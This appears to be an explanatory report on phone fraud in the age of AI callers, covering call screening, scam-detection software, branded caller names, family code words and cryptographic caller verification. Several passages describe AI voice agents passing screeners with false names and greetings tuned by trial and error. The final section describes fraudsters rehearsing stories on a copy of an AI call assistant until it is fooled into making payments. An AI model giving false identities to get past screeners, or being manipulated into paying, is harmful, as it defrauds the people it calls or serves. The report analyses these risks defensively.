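The law sometimes gives callers a reason to avoid making nuisance calls. The Congressional Research Service describes an FCC database of reassigned phone numbers. A company that checks it before dialling is protected from liability if the database wrongly shows that a number still belongs to the person who consented to be called.

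Unanswered calls cost fraudsters money too, which slows the spiral. But this works poorly as a limit, because sellers of cheap products would give up before the most profitable fraudsters did.

Pollsters have already moved part of their work off the phone. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) describes 1,289 interviews, of which 282 (22%) were by phone, 740 by text and 267 online. Others have moved less. Fox News (2026), for example, still completes about three-quarters of its interviews by phone. Given these figures and the steady British survey results, the shift away from the phone looks gradual.

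### Screening before the phone rings

Apple added call screening to iPhones with iOS 26 in September 2025. The phone asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, then shows the reply as text so the owner can decide whether to pick up. The owner can also silence unknown callers. Android phones have had similar features for years.

Call-screening tools protect only the people who use them. Apple's tool is off by default, and Schlinger found that answer rates had not fallen six months after its release. Schlinger's company sells phone campaigns, so it has an interest in this finding, but low uptake would explain it. In Britain, the share of smartphone users who said they used a screening service was 26% in 2022 and 25% in 2024.

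Screening also makes answer rates harder to measure. According to Hiya's *Apple's iOS26 Call Screening*, the phone may log a caller's exchange with the screener as an answered call even if the owner never picks up. A company's answer rate could then rise while it reached fewer people.

The screener's bigger weakness is that it asks who is calling but doesn't check the answer. A simple recording may fail to respond at the right moment, but an AI agent can give any name and reason its operator chooses. Campaigns already tailor their greetings to the software. *iOS 26 Update Best Practices*, a guide for political campaigns and survey organisations, recommends writing a clear, trustworthy greeting for Apple's system. A fraudster could try hundreds of greetings and keep the one that gets the most people to answer.

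Screening may favour AI callers over human ones. Suppose every phone screens calls, each exchange takes ten seconds, and one call in ten gets through. At the prices used earlier, screening adds about 21 cents to the cost of each answered call for Retell's default agent, but 97 cents for an American telemarketer who talks for half of each paid hour. A small clinic whose receptionist makes the calls would face a similar disadvantage.

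### Warnings during the call

Phone software can also listen to a conversation and warn the user about a likely scam. Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes a feature that is off by default, runs entirely on the phone and keeps no audio or transcript. Google warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate".

An early version of Google's Scam Detection missed obvious frauds. In Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), a reviewer had a colleague pose as a bank, offer a prize in return for gift cards and ask for a wire transfer to a foreign bank. The phone gave no warning, even when the reviewer slowly read out a social security number. A script supplied by Google triggered the alert on one of two attempts. The software also monitored calls only when the caller hid the number, and did not check calls from saved contacts, so a fraudster who spoofed a relative's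 number would have escaped detection.

That test was run on unfinished software two years ago, so it is weak evidence of accuracy today. Google's explanation of the misses still applies. The company said it wanted to warn people only when it was nearly certain, because they would learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

That caution is justified because most of a detector's warnings can be wrong when scams are rare. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a detector on 76 harmless text conversations written to resemble the start of a scam, and it wrongly flagged 6.6% of them (margin of error 2.8% to 14.5%). If a detector with that error rate checked 1,000 phone calls, including ten scams, and caught eight of the scams, it would also flag about 65 honest calls, so only about one warning in nine would be right.

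Most honest calls look less like scams than those test conversations did, so the real error rate should be lower. But for nine in ten warnings to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest calls. That is difficult with speech alone, because a fraudster posing as an official may use much the same words as a real official. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which studied warnings in a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, identifies this similarity as a source of false alarms.

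A warning also has to arrive before the victim acts. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that a detector can make useful predictions before a call ends, but did not measure how long the detector takes once the fraudulent part begins. The English test used scripted dialogues and synthetic speech, without the background noise and interruptions of real calls. The researchers advise against using these predictions to block calls automatically.

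Some people will ignore even a correct warning. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 21% of landline users said they would at least sometimes answer a call that came with a warning. Just over half of those worried about missing something important, and 36% were confident they could spot a fraud themselves. About one in ten landline users would always or usually ignore such a warning. According to Commsrisk, the proportion was the same for mobile users, and younger people were especially likely to ignore warnings.

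If someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number, Google's in-call protection displays a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. The protection doesn't depend on interpreting speech, so a more fluent AI voice doesn't help a scammer avoid it. It covers only frauds that involve screen sharing, but few honest callers would trigger it.

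Software that listens to calls also raises privacy concerns. The person at the other end may not have agreed to have the conversation analysed, and a call could include medical results or bank details. Processing the call on the phone keeps those details off a company's servers, but limits the detector to models that a phone can run. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes removing private information before the detector examines the conversation, with settings that users can adjust. Removing too much could hide evidence of fraud, since a request for an account number is often the clearest sign.

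### Business names on the screen

In Hiya's survey, people said the business's name was the information most likely to make them answer. Hiya sells branded calling, which displays that name, and survey answers are weaker evidence than a trial. A bank could test the claim by showing its name on a random half of its calls, then comparing how many calls in each half are answered and how many lead to a conversation.

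In 2024, a fifth of British mobile users with a call-screening service said it could identify certain brands, such as their bank. The other 80% did not mention this feature and would have no easy way to tell a bank's unnamed call from a fraudster's.

A displayed name also gives fraudsters a new target. In the model, the name helps only while it is much harder for unwanted callers to get than for honest ones. If a front company got one, people who had learned to trust displayed names might be less careful than before.

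### Calling back and family code words

Hanging up and ringing a known number, such as the one on the back of a bank card, works no matter how convincing the caller's voice is. Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* (2026) advises people not to ring back numbers they don't recognise, partly because some charge premium rates. It also advises them to hang up if they suspect a scam at all, and to take time to think.

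When customers hang up and call back, honest organisations have more calls to answer and customers may have to wait. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 calls a day about suspicious payments, half of those customers hang up and call back, and each return call takes six minutes. The bank would need another 500 hours of staff time a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Customers who had to queue might give up, and a thief could keep using their card.

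Calling a relative back is an easier way to check who called, but it doesn't work if the relative doesn't answer. Fraudsters who clone a voice can claim that the relative's phone is lost or broken. A code word agreed in person helps in that case, because fraudsters can't learn it from recordings of the relative's voice if the relative has never said it in public.

A code word works only if the person who answers remembers it, asks the caller for it while frightened, and never says it first. The family should also change it after use, since anyone listening to the call could repeat it. No controlled trial reported here measured how often people remember and ask for the word under pressure. An experiment could give a code word to families who agree in advance to a harmless staged emergency call, then make the call several months later.

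*CallShield* (2026) describes an automatic way to verify a caller's identity. Two people first share a secret key away from the phone network. During a call, their phones use the key to confirm who is calling through a watermark, which is data hidden in the call's audio. Because a phone line can corrupt some of the hidden bits, the system includes its own rules for sending data over a noisy connection. It needs no changes to the phone network, and neither person has to remember to ask an identifying question.

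Verification that relies on a key shared in advance works only between trusted contacts. It could expose a caller using a clone of a grandson's voice, but it can't help someone decide whether a first call from a new clinic is genuine.

### Who pays for caution

People who ignore calls from unknown numbers can miss conversations they needed. Information Security Buzz reports that in a survey of 1,000 Americans by the privacy company Cloaked, two-thirds had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number, and one in three had missed a call from a healthcare provider. ConsumerAffairs' *Why Americans are letting calls go to voicemail* describes a survey in which 82% ignored even important calls for fear of scams. Companies that sell protection from unwanted calls have an interest in such results, and neither survey measured how much harm the missed calls did.

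A voicemail may be enough when a clinic only needs to confirm an appointment. It is less useful when a nurse has to ask about symptoms or can't leave private results in a message. If patients answer a quarter of calls, staff need four attempts on average to reach one, and if the answer rate falls to a tenth, they need ten.

Pollsters face a different problem because they need a representative sample and can't simply replace people who don't pick up. Before AI agents arrived, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) warned that apps were marking survey organisations' numbers as spam. It expected this to reduce responses, raise costs and possibly increase bias.

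In NOTUS's *Apple’s New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry*, pollsters discuss ways around iPhone screening. They could ask people to save the pollster's number, but that doesn't help with a state poll of people who have never heard from the pollster. They could also use volunteers from online panels, but they would give up random selection. Pollsters who draw names from a voter list know each person's chance of selection, which they need to calculate how far the sample might differ from the whole electorate.

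People who can't screen their calls are the most exposed to phone fraud. In Britain, 19% of landline users have a handset that doesn't show the caller's number, and 56% have no screening service. Yet 43% of landline users answer every call when they are free to, compared with 29% of mobile users. As more mobile owners turn on screening, fraudsters will probably find it more profitable to concentrate on landlines.

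Some people may give up their landline instead. WSOC TV's *Unwanted calls* (2026) reports that Alma Oliphant and her husband were considering this after a barrage of spoofed scam calls. That would stop the calls, but anyone who had only the landline number could no longer call them.

### When AI answers an AI caller

An AI assistant could answer every call for its owner and deal with routine ones itself. If a clinic's agent rang to move an appointment, the assistant could check the owner's calendar and agree on a new time. Unlike a frightened person, it could follow a rule never to give out a password, however urgent the caller sounded.

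But the assistant would become a target for fraudsters, who could test stories on their own copy until one worked, then use that story on everyone with the same software. The damage would be small if the assistant only took messages, but if it could make payments, it might lose its owner's money without the owner knowing anyone had called. Owners should therefore approve any payment themselves, after checking it through a separate channel.

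Some people already try to make AI calls more expensive for the operator. Zhou describes Chinese phone users who do this by asking AI sales agents to recite a classical text. The blocking app Robokiller uses recorded "answer bots" to keep callers talking, according to the Congressional Research Service. An assistant would have to stretch the average answered call from Retell's default agent from three minutes to 14 to make it cost as much as one from the American telemarketer in the screening example. The operator could avoid most of the added cost by telling the agent to hang up after a few minutes without progress.

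Software at both ends of a call could check a digital key, which people can't do by ear. A bank's agent could prove its identity to the customer's assistant before either mentioned an account. Joel Bernstein of Somos proposed something similar, with tokens for vetted callers. Once the two programs can identify each other, though, they have little reason to speak aloud. The clinic could send its new appointment time as data and keep voice calls for patients who need to talk to someone.
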